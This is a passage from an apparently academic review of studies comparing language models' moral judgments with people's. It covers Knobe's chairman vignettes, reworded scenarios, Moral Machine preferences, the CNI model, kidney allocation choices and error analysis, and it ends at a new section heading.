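Knobe's chairman study was the first of eight that Almeida and colleagues replicated with language models. As in a recent human replication, each model rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved before answering whether he had acted intentionally. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 answered yes in every usable run of the harm story and in no run of the help story. Knobe's participants answered yes 82% of the time for the harm story and 23% for the help story. The gap between the two stories was therefore 100 percentage points for the three models and 59 for people.

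Llama 2 showed a weaker asymmetry than the other three models. It scored .39 on Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no relationship between story and answer) to 1 (a perfect relationship), while the others scored 1. Knobe's original percentages give a value of about .59, so all four models reproduced the direction of the human effect but not its size.

The vice-president says "but" in one of Knobe's stories and "and" in the other. In the replication vignettes that Almeida and colleagues print, the vice-president says "but" in both, so the conjunction can't explain the three models' perfect split.

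Exaggeration was common in the other studies too. In the deception study, GPT-4's average answers correlated .96 with people's across nine cases, but it gave the same answer in every run for six of them, while between 10% and 40% of people departed from the expected answer. GPT-4 was also stricter about lying. It was less likely than people to call a lie obligatory in three similar cases, including one in which a woman recovering from a heart attack asks her sister for news of her son, and the sister knows that the truth would kill the woman. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* reports that, in dilemmas about driverless cars, GPT-4 models shared the direction of most human preferences but often held them more strongly.

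In a much larger replication by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which recounts these figures, adds that the effects were often larger than in people and that some were statistically significant where the original study found no significant effect. Low variation in the model's answers probably explains part of this, because it allows even a tiny difference between two conditions to pass a significance test.

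Almeida and colleagues tested finished chat models, so their results don't show which stage of training produces the asymmetry. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma before and after fine-tuning. People rated harmful side effects as much more intentional than helpful ones (7.62 against 4.47). Before fine-tuning, when the models had only been trained to predict text, their ratings of the two kinds of side effect largely overlapped. Fine-tuning increased the gap in all three.

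This is some evidence against the simplest word-association account. If the words that tend to appear near "intentionally" in ordinary text were enough to produce the asymmetry, the models trained only on text should already show it clearly. But such models are often bad at using rating scales, and a model that can't use the scale would give similar ratings to everything. These models could have the associations but show them in their ratings only after fine-tuning has taught them to answer questions.

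### What the missing spread means

How much the 100% and 0% count against a verdict match depends on the linking assumption. If each run stands for one participant, the three models failed, because none of their runs matched the 18% of people who said the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally. If each model stands for a typical participant, its answers are right, since a typical participant says yes to the harm and no to the help, and would presumably say so again if asked a hundred times. But researchers who choose the second reading can't say anything about effect size, because for a yes-or-no question it depends on how many people disagree.

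Those who want the first reading have tried to restore the variation. Liu and colleagues ran one model at five temperatures and found no consistent improvement in its agreement with people. Giving models a participant's age, gender and occupation improved agreement for nine of the ten they tested, but adding a life story brought no reliable further gain. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model produced worse agreement than using a typical single model.

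Another approach is to ask the model what share of people would choose each answer. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of human experiments in a common format, does this because models' repeated answers cluster so tightly. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the best models came fairly close on text experiments, scoring 0.10, compared with 0.05 for two halves of the human sample and 0.28 for random answers. But this tests only what a model knows about people's verdicts. A model could correctly predict that 82% of people will call the harm intentional and still give a different verdict itself.

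### Rewording that changes the meaning

In the best-known early study, Dillion and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone, and its ratings correlated .95 with people's. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) put 30 of these scenarios in a standard format and had new participants and four models rate them from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlations with people's ratings were even higher, at .97 for GPT-3.5 and .99 for the other three models.

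These numbers are less impressive than they look because the original 30 scenarios test little more than whether a model can tell good deeds from bad. People's average ratings range from 2.4 to 3.4 for the 16 good deeds and from −3.5 to −1.9 for the 14 bad ones, with none in between. A rater who gave every good deed +4 and every bad deed −4 would also correlate with these averages at .99.

Schröder and colleagues then changed the meaning of each scenario by altering only a few words, sometimes a single letter. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became "to shave him". Some of the 374 participants rated the original scenarios, and the rest rated the reworded ones. Both the participants and the models received instructions warning that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that the surprising words were not errors.

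| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Correlation between own original and reworded ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | .54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .46 | .89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | .99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | .80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | .83 | 1.25 |

When the wording of the item about the elder's beard changed from "shame" to "shave", people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's only rose from −3.90 to −3.82. People rated a campaign to free "wrongfully" convicted prisoners 2.60 and one to free "rightfully" convicted prisoners −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. GPT-4o-mini also rated trying to find the key to an expensive briefcase, which is suspicious, slightly higher than trying to find its owner, which is kind.

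Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the correlations of .46 to .64. Individual ratings did vary a lot, and people may not have had settled opinions about new scenarios that may seem absurd, such as the one in which someone closes an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". But nearly 190 people rated each version, so the averages are stable. The published standard deviations imply that averages from a second sample of the same size would correlate with the first at about .98.

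Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalize by similarity of wording rather than meaning. This seems right for GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings of the *original* scenarios correlated .52 with people's ratings of the reworded ones, and its ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated only .01 higher. The conclusion is too strong for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings shifted with the rewording about half as far as people's did on average. Their correlations between original and reworded ratings did not differ significantly from the human one after correction for multiple tests, although separate regression lines for people and each model fitted better than a single shared line.

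It is unclear whether current models still fail in this way. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs on models from 2026, though it would take an afternoon. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a current one would very likely distinguish shaving from shaming. To pass the test, though, it would also have to change its rating by about as much as people do, and newer models still have trouble with the size of effects.

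### Changing only the labels and the order

Unlike Schröder and colleagues, who changed the meaning, Oh and Demberg changed only the presentation, so a model that judges the content should give the same answers as before. In their dilemmas, a driverless car's brakes have failed, and the model chooses between two outcomes labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2". They first repeated an earlier study by Takemoto on Llama 2 7B and got almost identical results. When they relabeled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave an unusable answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

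A model that always chooses (B) shouldn't appear to have any moral preferences, so Oh and Demberg suspected a problem with the earlier study's dilemmas. The option that saved the larger group was Case 1 about three times out of four, and so was the option that saved pets instead of people. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor larger groups over smaller ones and pets over people. The earlier study had not balanced the order of the options, which experimenters routinely do to prevent this.

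With balanced materials, some models' preferences shrank to almost nothing, while larger ones such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B still had several. But many individual choices depended on the format.

| Model | Choices that changed when labels became (A) and (B) | Choices that changed when the outcomes swapped places | Same choice in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 52% | 0% |
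| Mistral 7B | 38% | 78% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 43% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 19% | 12.6% |

A model that always picked the same label regardless of content would choose a different outcome in 100% of the swaps, so Mistral's 78% suggests that it was mostly following the label. The last column is a very demanding standard, because a single change in any of the 16 formats counts as a failure, and people would also waver on some of these dilemmas. A fair comparison would give people the same variants. Even so, if a model changes one choice in five when the labels change, its verdicts are not stable enough to compare with anyone's.

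More recent models may be steadier. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased their instructions to ten models, mostly from 2025 and 2026, a score for agreement with human findings changed by at most 8.8 percentage points. Individual answers can still change in opposite directions and cancel out in the overall score, so this doesn't replace a check like Oh and Demberg's.

### Whether the model has seen the answers

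Data contamination occurs when the data used to test a model were also in its training text. The vignettes, average ratings and conclusions of famous studies are widely available online, so a model may be able to recall people's verdicts without judging anything. This is mainly a concern when a replication succeeds.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, describes several ways to check for contamination, meaning that test items were in a model's training text. If the developer has published that text, researchers can search it for the items. For commercial models, they can use items that are very unlikely to have been in the training text, or data published after the model's stated cutoff date, though outsiders can't verify that date. These indirect checks can miss contamination.

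As another check, Wu and colleagues gave models without internet access the materials of published experiments and asked for each paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 of 175 exactly, and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. Models did not match people significantly better on the experiments whose titles they came nearest to recalling. This is reassuring, but a model might remember a study's findings without remembering its title.

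Liu and colleagues argue that memory can't explain their results because the models recognized most of the 12 classic studies in the set but still reproduced them badly. They point out that knowing a study's conclusion is very different from producing the range of answers that hundreds of people gave. This is a good defense of a negative result, but a model that had learned only Knobe's main finding would answer yes to the first story and no to the second every time, as three of Almeida and colleagues' models did. Recall could therefore produce an effect that is in the right direction but too large, with no variation in the answers, and only new vignettes can rule out recall.

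### Replications on models of 2025 and 2026

CogGym is the broadest recent test. It tests 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments from 100 papers, covering moral judgment, causal reasoning, language and other topics. For each experiment, Wu and colleagues compute *R*², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's. On text experiments, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.59, against 0.93 for the split-half benchmark. When Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new people for 15 of the experiments, the new participants' answers matched the original ones with an *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

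An *R*² of 0.59 corresponds to a correlation of about .77, well below the .95 that Dillion and colleagues found with a much older model. The lower figure doesn't show that models have become worse, because CogGym is a harder test. The vignettes in a typical experiment differ in one or two details, and people's answers may differ only slightly, so a model can't get a high score just by telling heroism from cruelty. The harder test is more relevant to a claim about moral judgment, but CogGym's overall average also covers other topics, and a model's fit varies widely between experiments even within a topic.

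Larger open models matched people better than smaller ones. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for size, newer models had no reliable advantage on text. Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on human choices, scored lower (0.42) than the ordinary chat version of the same model (0.48).

Superior ability doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro diverged from people in the 11 experiments whose papers reported accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that people averaged 79% accuracy and Gemini 73%, and that Gemini tended to match people more closely where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. This check can't settle the question for most moral vignettes, which have no agreed answer key.

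Liu and colleagues compared model and human data on 12 studies, including Knobe's, using mostly the smaller and cheaper models from recent families. They used one score for whether the model's data led to the same conclusion as the human data, and another for whether the effects were the same size. On the first score, where 1 is full agreement, the best combination of model and participant description reached 0.53. The second score used the concordance coefficient. The highest result was 0.27, while a perfect human replication would score about 0.93 after allowing for chance.

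Some of the models, including the one with the best score, had roughly the right overall scale of effects, which is surprising after so many reports of exaggeration. The second score was low because they were wrong about which effects are large and which are small. Across studies, the correlation between human and model effect sizes never exceeded .31. A researcher therefore can't fix the mismatch by shrinking all of a model's effects by the same factor.

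### What a successful replication would support

To match human verdicts, a model should come about as close to the human answers as a new group of people would, in direction, effect size, spread and item correlation. It should keep its answers when only the labels, order or phrasing change, and change them as people do when the meaning changes. At least some of the vignettes should be new. A model that met these standards would support a claim such as "this release, prompted in this way, gives the same answers as American adults to short cases about side effects." None of the replications above supports a claim quite that strong. The evidence on Knobe's two chairman stories supports the weaker claim that several models give the majority answer to both.

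Even the stronger claim would apply only to the question the researchers asked, as a study of whistleblowing shows. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the physician's character and likely motives on six-point scales.

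In the main comparison, the models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with people's at .90 to .95. High correlations are easy to get with only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings correlated at .92 even though it rated the silent physician and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08. Still, like people, every model generally rated reporting the fraud as showing better character than staying silent.

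People and the models disagreed about why the physician reported. Reporting did not change people's ratings of how much the physician wanted to help others (a difference of −0.01 points), but it raised every model's rating of that motive, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. It also raised people's ratings of a wish to harm a colleague by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings of that motive changed little or inconsistently. In four of the five models, hostile motives were less strongly associated with bad character than they were in people. Wu and Dreher note that associations between ratings given together don't show how anyone reached them. But the motive ratings are verdicts too, and a researcher who had asked only about character would have reported a close match.

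## Testing whether the same factors carry the same weight

People and a language model can give the same verdicts but differ in which features of a case affect their answers and by how much. To test for a factor match, researchers vary those features and measure how much people's answers and the model's answers change.

### Measuring one feature while others vary

Knobe changed one feature of his story, whether the side effect was good or bad. A factorial study changes several features and tests every combination. Three features with two values each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of a story, but nine give 512. A conjoint study avoids testing all 512 by setting each feature's value at random for every case, which is usually a choice between two options.

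Researchers usually summarize a conjoint study with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability of a choice when one feature changes and the others vary at random. To estimate it, they subtract the average answer for cases where the feature has one value from the average for cases where it has the other. The other features are about equally common in both groups, so their effects cancel out.

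Suppose a model has to save either a group of women or a group of men, and the groups also differ at random in size and age. If it saves the women 70% of the time and the men 30%, the AMCE of gender is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An AMCE of 0 means the feature makes no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 means it decides every case.

An AMCE is an average over the scenarios tested, so it depends on which scenarios are included. If most of them set one person against ten, group size will probably settle the choice and gender will have a small AMCE. If the groups are equal in size, gender could have a much larger AMCE for the same model. AMCEs for people and for a model are therefore comparable only if both come from the same mix of scenarios.

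### Whom a driverless car should spare

The best-known conjoint study in moral psychology is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars whose brakes have failed. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) turned the experiment's pictures into text and generated 50,000 scenarios. In one, the car can continue straight and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The scenarios vary nine features, including species, age, sex, group size and whether the pedestrians are obeying the law.

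Takemoto tested four models, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the comparison to 52, the newest from late 2024. The AMCEs below are for the GPT-4 versions released between March 2023 and January 2024. The human figures are approximate because the paper doesn't always give the same number for them.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
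| Larger group over smaller | 0.6 | above 0.9 |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.2 | −0.1 |

People spared humans rather than pets in about 80% of choices, and GPT-4 did so in more than 95%. People and GPT-4 had preferences in the same direction in five of the six rows, but the difference in strength varied. GPT-4's preference for humans over pets was about one and a half times as strong as people's, while its preference for pedestrians was five times as strong. Part of this variation is a ceiling effect, since no AMCE can exceed 1. Still, relative to being human, being a pedestrian mattered far more to GPT-4's choices than to people's.

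The study measures the distance between a model's whole profile and people's by squaring the nine gaps between their AMCEs, adding them up and taking the square root. Dividing this distance by 3, the square root of nine, gives a typical gap per feature. The closest model, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, had a distance of 0.6, or about 0.2 per feature. The newer GPT-4o models were mostly at 0.9 to 1.0. The smaller Gemma 2 models were the farthest, at about 2.0.

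Larger open models tended to be closer to people (the rank correlation between size and distance was −.54), but newer ones were not reliably closer. The distance doubled from 0.8 for Llama 3 8B to 1.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favored passengers (−0.7), and the next strongly favored pedestrians (0.7). A claim about a model's factor weights therefore has to specify the exact release. The figures for small models are the least trustworthy because they come from Takemoto's prompts, where a habit of answering "Case 1" can look like a moral preference.

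### How the harm comes about

Most of the Moral Machine's features describe the victims, but moral psychologists are often more interested in the causal role of the harm, such as whether someone's death is a means to saving others or only a side effect. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 stories about moral permissibility and 144 about causation from 24 cognitive science papers. Experts labeled the features of each story, and 25 people answered a yes-or-no question about it.

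In one of the moral stories, a teenager is about to set off an explosive charge by accident, which would bring a skyscraper down on everyone nearby. You can stop him only by dropping a cinderblock on his head. Killing him is a means of saving the others, it requires personal force, and he would die anyway. Of the people asked, 72% said dropping the block was permissible.

The models of the time weighted the features of the stories quite differently from people. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference either way. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's greater reluctance to approve of personal force. People were more willing to approve of an action that also saved the person acting, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned toward actions that benefited only others. GPT-4 gave the same answer as people (yes, no or divided) on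 42% of the moral stories, and no other model did better.

Nie and colleagues compute average marginal component effects (AMCEs), but nobody had assigned the stories' features at random. The stories with inevitable deaths may differ from the others in ways that the labels miss. Since people and models judged the same stories, the gaps between their AMCEs show that they respond differently to something, though it may not be the labeled feature. A gap could also arise because a model fails to notice a feature. When the team gave an older OpenAI model a few examples and asked it to label the features, it got the moral ones right 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two labels.

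Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, controlled the features more tightly by generating the dilemmas from a template. They started from a causal diagram, had GPT-4 fill in the details and assembled the pieces into stories. Each of the 50 scenarios has eight versions, which cross three features: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether the agent acts or fails to act. In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. In the "inevitable" version, the city would have closed the park anyway.

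The team tested ten of the scenarios on 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. People and both models rated avoidable harm as less permissible than inevitable harm, and harm as a means as less permissible than harm as a side effect. In people, avoidability had the larger effect (0.24 against 0.09 on the permissibility ratings). Neither people nor models judged actions more harshly than omissions, although people often do in other studies. The wording may explain this. When Noor "acts," she renovates the park herself, but when she "fails to act," she doesn't stop a colleague from renovating it, so the two versions also differ in who does the renovating.

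GPT-4 distinguished means from side effects in this study but not clearly in *MoCa*. A plausible reason is that the template states the causal role outright, with phrases such as "as a means to," while a reader of the skyscraper story has to infer that the teenager's death is a means. If so, GPT-4 gave weight to the feature when the text stated it and little or none when the text only implied it.

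### Consequences, norms and a preference for doing nothing

In the classic trolley problem, killing one person would save five. People who refuse to kill may be following the norm against killing, or they may just prefer not to act. Because the norm always forbids the choice with the better consequences, a refusal could reflect either strong concern for the norm or weak concern for the consequences. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) point out both ambiguities in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*.

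The CNI model separates the three influences by adding dilemmas in which a norm requires the action and dilemmas in which acting does more harm than good. *Beyond Trolleyology* defines *C* as sensitivity to consequences, *N* as sensitivity to moral norms, and *I* as a general preference for inaction over action. In the model, a person bases the answer on the consequences with probability *C*. If they don't, they base it on the norm with probability *N*. If they use neither, they refuse to act with probability *I* and otherwise act.

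Multiplying along the branches gives the probability of acting in each type of dilemma. Let *g* = (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*), the probability that neither the consequences nor the norm decides the response and the response is to act. In an invented example, a guard can either kill a prisoner or stop a colleague from killing him.

| Dilemma | Example | Probability of acting | *C* = 0, *N* = 0.5, *I* = 0.2 | *C* = 0, *N* = 0, *I* = 0.6 |
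|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids, benefits exceed costs | Kill him, saving many lives | *C* + *g* | 40% | 40% |
| Norm forbids, costs exceed benefits | Kill him, preventing a small theft | *g* | 40% | 40% |
| Norm requires, benefits exceed costs | Stop the killing, allowing a small theft | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + *g* | 90% | 40% |
| Norm requires, costs exceed benefits | Stop the killing, allowing many deaths | (1 − *C*)*N* + *g* | 90% | 40% |

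The last two columns describe two imaginary respondents. Both refuse to act in 60% of the trolley-like dilemmas in the first row, so a study that used only those dilemmas would find that the two match perfectly. But the first respondent has real concern for norms and a strong bias toward acting, while the second has no concern for norms and a slight bias toward doing nothing. When a norm requires a costly act, the first acts 90% of the time and the second 40%.

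The equations also provide a check on the model. Subtracting the second row from the first gives an estimate of *C*, and so does subtracting the fourth from the third. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the model doesn't fit the data.

In *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, Wu and Deng (2025) applied the CNI model to three open language models, using 12 realistic scenarios with four versions each. The first four columns of figures show how often each model accepted the action when told that nobody would observe its decision.

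| Model | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly | *C* | *N* | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0 | .50 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | .05 | .61 | .82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0 | .21 | .21 |

The norms affected all three models and the consequences hardly affected any, but the models differed greatly in their preference for inaction. Wu and Deng did not test people, but *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* allows a rough comparison. It reports values of .12 for *C*, .25 for *N* and .45 for *I* in a human sample that included people with and without internet addiction. DeepSeek-R1 comes close to that sample on norms but has a much weaker preference for inaction, while the other two models have a much stronger one. The human *I* is an unreliable benchmark,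 because Ng and colleagues report that people's *I* scores are much less stable when they retake the test (a correlation of .41) than their *C* and *N* scores (above .80).

*C*, the sensitivity to consequences, can't go below zero, so it came out as zero for Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 even though both accepted required actions *more* often when the costs exceeded the benefits. These reversals may well be noise. Wu and Deng asked each question ten times, but at temperature 0, where answers barely change from run to run. Each percentage is therefore based on little more than 12 separate answers, and the 17-point reversals amount to two scenarios each. The difference in readiness to act is much less likely to be noise, since DeepSeek-R1 accepted about two-thirds of the forbidden, beneficial actions and Qwen accepted none.

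Even a perfect match on *C*, *N* and *I* would not show that a model and people go through the same steps. The branching path looks like a process in which someone considers the consequences, then the norm, and then falls back on a habit. *CAN Algorithm* describes a rival, the DNA model, in which norms and consequences compete in parallel and the stronger one wins. In the DNA model, one of the two determines the answer with probability *D*, and the norm does so in a certain share of those cases. Otherwise, the person acts with probability *A*.

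The two models are the same equations with different parameters. If *D* = *C* + (1 − *C*)*N*, the norm's share is (1 − *C*)*N*/*D*, and *A* = 1 − *I*, both predict the same rate of acting in every row. For example, *C* = 0.2, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5 predict rates of 40%, 20%, 80% and 60%, as do *D* = 0.6, a norm's share of two-thirds and *A* = 0.5. Answers to these four types of dilemma therefore cannot favor one account over the other, however many are collected.

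### When the averages match but the procedures differ

Similarly, AMCEs do not identify the process that produced the judgments. Suppose people and a model judge whether a doctor may give a patient a risky treatment as part of a trial. The cases vary in whether the patient consented and whether the trial will save one life or five. All the numbers are invented.

| | Weighted sum | Consent first |
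|---|---|---|
| No consent, one life | 20% | 30% |
| No consent, five lives | 40% | 30% |
| Consent, one life | 60% | 50% |
| Consent, five lives | 80% | 90% |

The first procedure adds 40 points for consent and 20 for the larger number of lives. The second checks consent first and considers the number of lives only if the patient consented. Both approve of the treatment half the time, and both have an AMCE of 0.4 for consent and 0.2 for lives. A researcher who compared only the averages would report a perfect factor match.

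The weighted sum and the consent-first rule differ in the interaction between the two features. In the weighted sum, saving five lives adds 20 points with or without consent. In the consent-first rule, it adds 40 points with consent and nothing without it. To detect this difference, the researcher has to test every combination of the two features and compare the effect of lives with and without consent. That takes about four times as many answers as estimating the average effect with the same precision. The extra answers are worth collecting, especially since GPT-4 reproduced interactions less often than main effects in the large replication by Cui and colleagues.

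Approval percentages can hide a factor's weight because they stop at 0 and 100. If consent alone brings approval to 97%, saving more lives can add at most 3 points, so the number of lives saved will appear not to matter even if moral judgment is a weighted sum of both factors. The test works best on cases where approval is far from both ends of the scale.

In a second test, the researcher raises the number of lives from five to five hundred and then to five million, still without consent. A person or model that adds up weighted factors will approve of the treatment at some point, while one that strictly puts consent first never will.

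These tests can rule out a simple weighted sum, but they can't prove that anything checks consent first. A procedure that considers both features at once and adds a bonus when they occur together would produce the same second column. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of how consistent models' moral choices are, found that models behave as if nearly stable principles guided them, but it rightly does not treat this as evidence of a moral faculty.

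Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, show how much can be learned from testing combinations of factors. They first asked models to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, and most pairs differed in only one respect. The models mostly agreed with the human majority in favoring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not on whether to favor patients with more dependents.

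The team then varied three features in every combination: patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had skin cancer in remission or were otherwise healthy. This gives eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, which 289 people judged. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but they could prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other features. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

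Dickerson and colleagues compare this to lexicographic ordering, in which one feature decides the choice and the others only break ties, as later letters do in a dictionary. The choices fit that description, but they also fit a weighted sum in which one feature outweighs the others combined. If youth is worth 4 points, light drinking 2 and good health 1, the younger patient is always chosen, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. Narrowing the age gap would help separate the two explanations. Between patients aged 30 and 31, a strict age-first rule would favor the younger one even if he drank heavily, whereas a weighted sum would probably not.

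The same paper shows that predictive success is weak evidence about procedure. Training Qwen 3 14B on kidney decisions by 132 people raised its accuracy on further decisions by the same people from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, which checks features one at a time, reached 78%, and a small neural network, which combines them through layers of weighted sums, reached 77%.

### When the weight depends on the question

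A feature's weight can also depend on which question the researcher asks about a case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, short cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The crime ranged from minor to critical, and the culprit from a stranger to a family member. For each case, the researchers asked one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it.

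The models answered yes more than 90% of the time on average when asked what is right or what they themselves would do, but only about half the time when asked what people do. Closeness to the culprit also had its largest effect on answers about what people do. For instance, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for a serious burglary, but that people don't.

The models' answers about people show that they can take closeness into account. Its small effect on the other two questions could mean that they don't use it when judging what is right. It could also be another ceiling effect, since closeness would have to overcome the models' strong tendency to say yes to reporting. Cases where the choice to report is less clear-cut, such as a colleague who takes home office supplies, would help distinguish these explanations.

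Testing for a factor match requires asking people and models the same question. If a researcher compared what models call right with what people do, a large difference in the weight of loyalty might come mostly from the difference in questions. The study provides little evidence about people. In a pilot, four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and the models' predictions of human behavior correlated well with their answers. But according to the paper's description, the annotators decided whether each crime *should* be reported, which is closer to asking what is right than what people would do.

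### Noticing a feature before weighing it

Nearly all these studies list the relevant features for the reader. A kidney case might give a patient's age, drinking and health, so the reader doesn't have to work out what to consider. In ordinary life, people have to pick out what matters from a mass of detail, and a model that gives a feature the right weight in a list might overlook it in a long story.

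Kilov and colleagues tested this with two sets of 12 vignettes, one from published research and one new. The new set had the morally loaded words removed and the important facts buried among irrelevant ones. Six models and a group of ordinary people each identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. In each experiment, almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

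On the published vignettes, four of the six models did significantly better than people at identifying the relevant features, and none did worse. On the new vignettes, three did significantly worse (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) and none did better. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features. The differences are moderate. Claude's score on identifying features implies that judges would prefer its answer to a person's about 41% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

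The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best of several responses to each vignette, partly for how persuasive it was. This makes the models' success on the published vignettes more impressive and their failure on the new ones less significant. The cause of the change is also unclear, because the second set was both new and harder to read. The models may have struggled with the buried facts, or they may have done well the first time because they had seen similar vignettes in training. Giving people and models the same new stories in a plain and a cluttered version would separate these explanations.

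For the same factors to carry the same weight, a model must also ignore what people ignore. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) tested whether incidental emotional material affects models' moral judgments. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, report that this material shifted the judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with fairly clear answers. People's moods can affect their judgments too, so a comparison would need human answers to the same material.

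Zhu and Lazar nevertheless think the pessimism about models has gone too far. Their paper is partly a reply to the study with buried facts, which Lazar co-wrote. They reexamined MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should mention. Leading models' free-form analyses had covered only about 70% of the checklist content. When Zhu and Lazar asked three of those models to write checklists, as the philosophers had, the models' checklists covered 84% to 89% of it.

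This is good evidence that a free-form answer understates the range of considerations a model can name, but weaker evidence about its skill in picking them out. A model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81%, and one with 8 billion covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since such small models do about as well as the leading ones, the test may mostly reward writing a long and varied list. MoReBench's dilemmas are also carefully edited, and Zhu and Lazar grant that a model could do well on them and still fail in messier settings where it has to work out for itself what matters.

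A model could also name a consideration without giving it any weight. It could list a patient's dependents among the things that matter, then choose the same patient whether he has two children or none. To test for this, the researcher has to change the number of children and see whether the choice changes.

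## Comparing errors and inconsistencies

People and a model may reach the same correct answer through different processes. A shared mistake is usually better evidence of a shared process, because fewer procedures lead to the same wrong answer than to the right one.

In children's subtraction, errors reveal more about the method used than correct answers do. Some children always take the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so they write 52 − 38 = 26. Others borrow for the ones column but forget to reduce the tens, and write 24. Both groups get 58 − 32 right, as does any child who can subtract. If a computer program also gave 26 for the first problem, we would have reason to suspect that it used the smaller-from-larger rule, and a few more errors of the same kind would make that hard to doubt.

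On harder problems, a wrong answer is weaker evidence of the rule behind it. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples how one colored grid turns into another. For each mistake, a language model edited a correct program for the puzzle, and the team kept the edited versions that produced the same wrong grid. This method reproduced about half of the human mistakes, with a median of two different programs per wrong grid. People and AI reasoning models also tended to make similar kinds of mistakes, adopting rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. They may take similar shortcuts, but a program that reproduces a mistake doesn't show how the solver came to make it.

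### Error consistency

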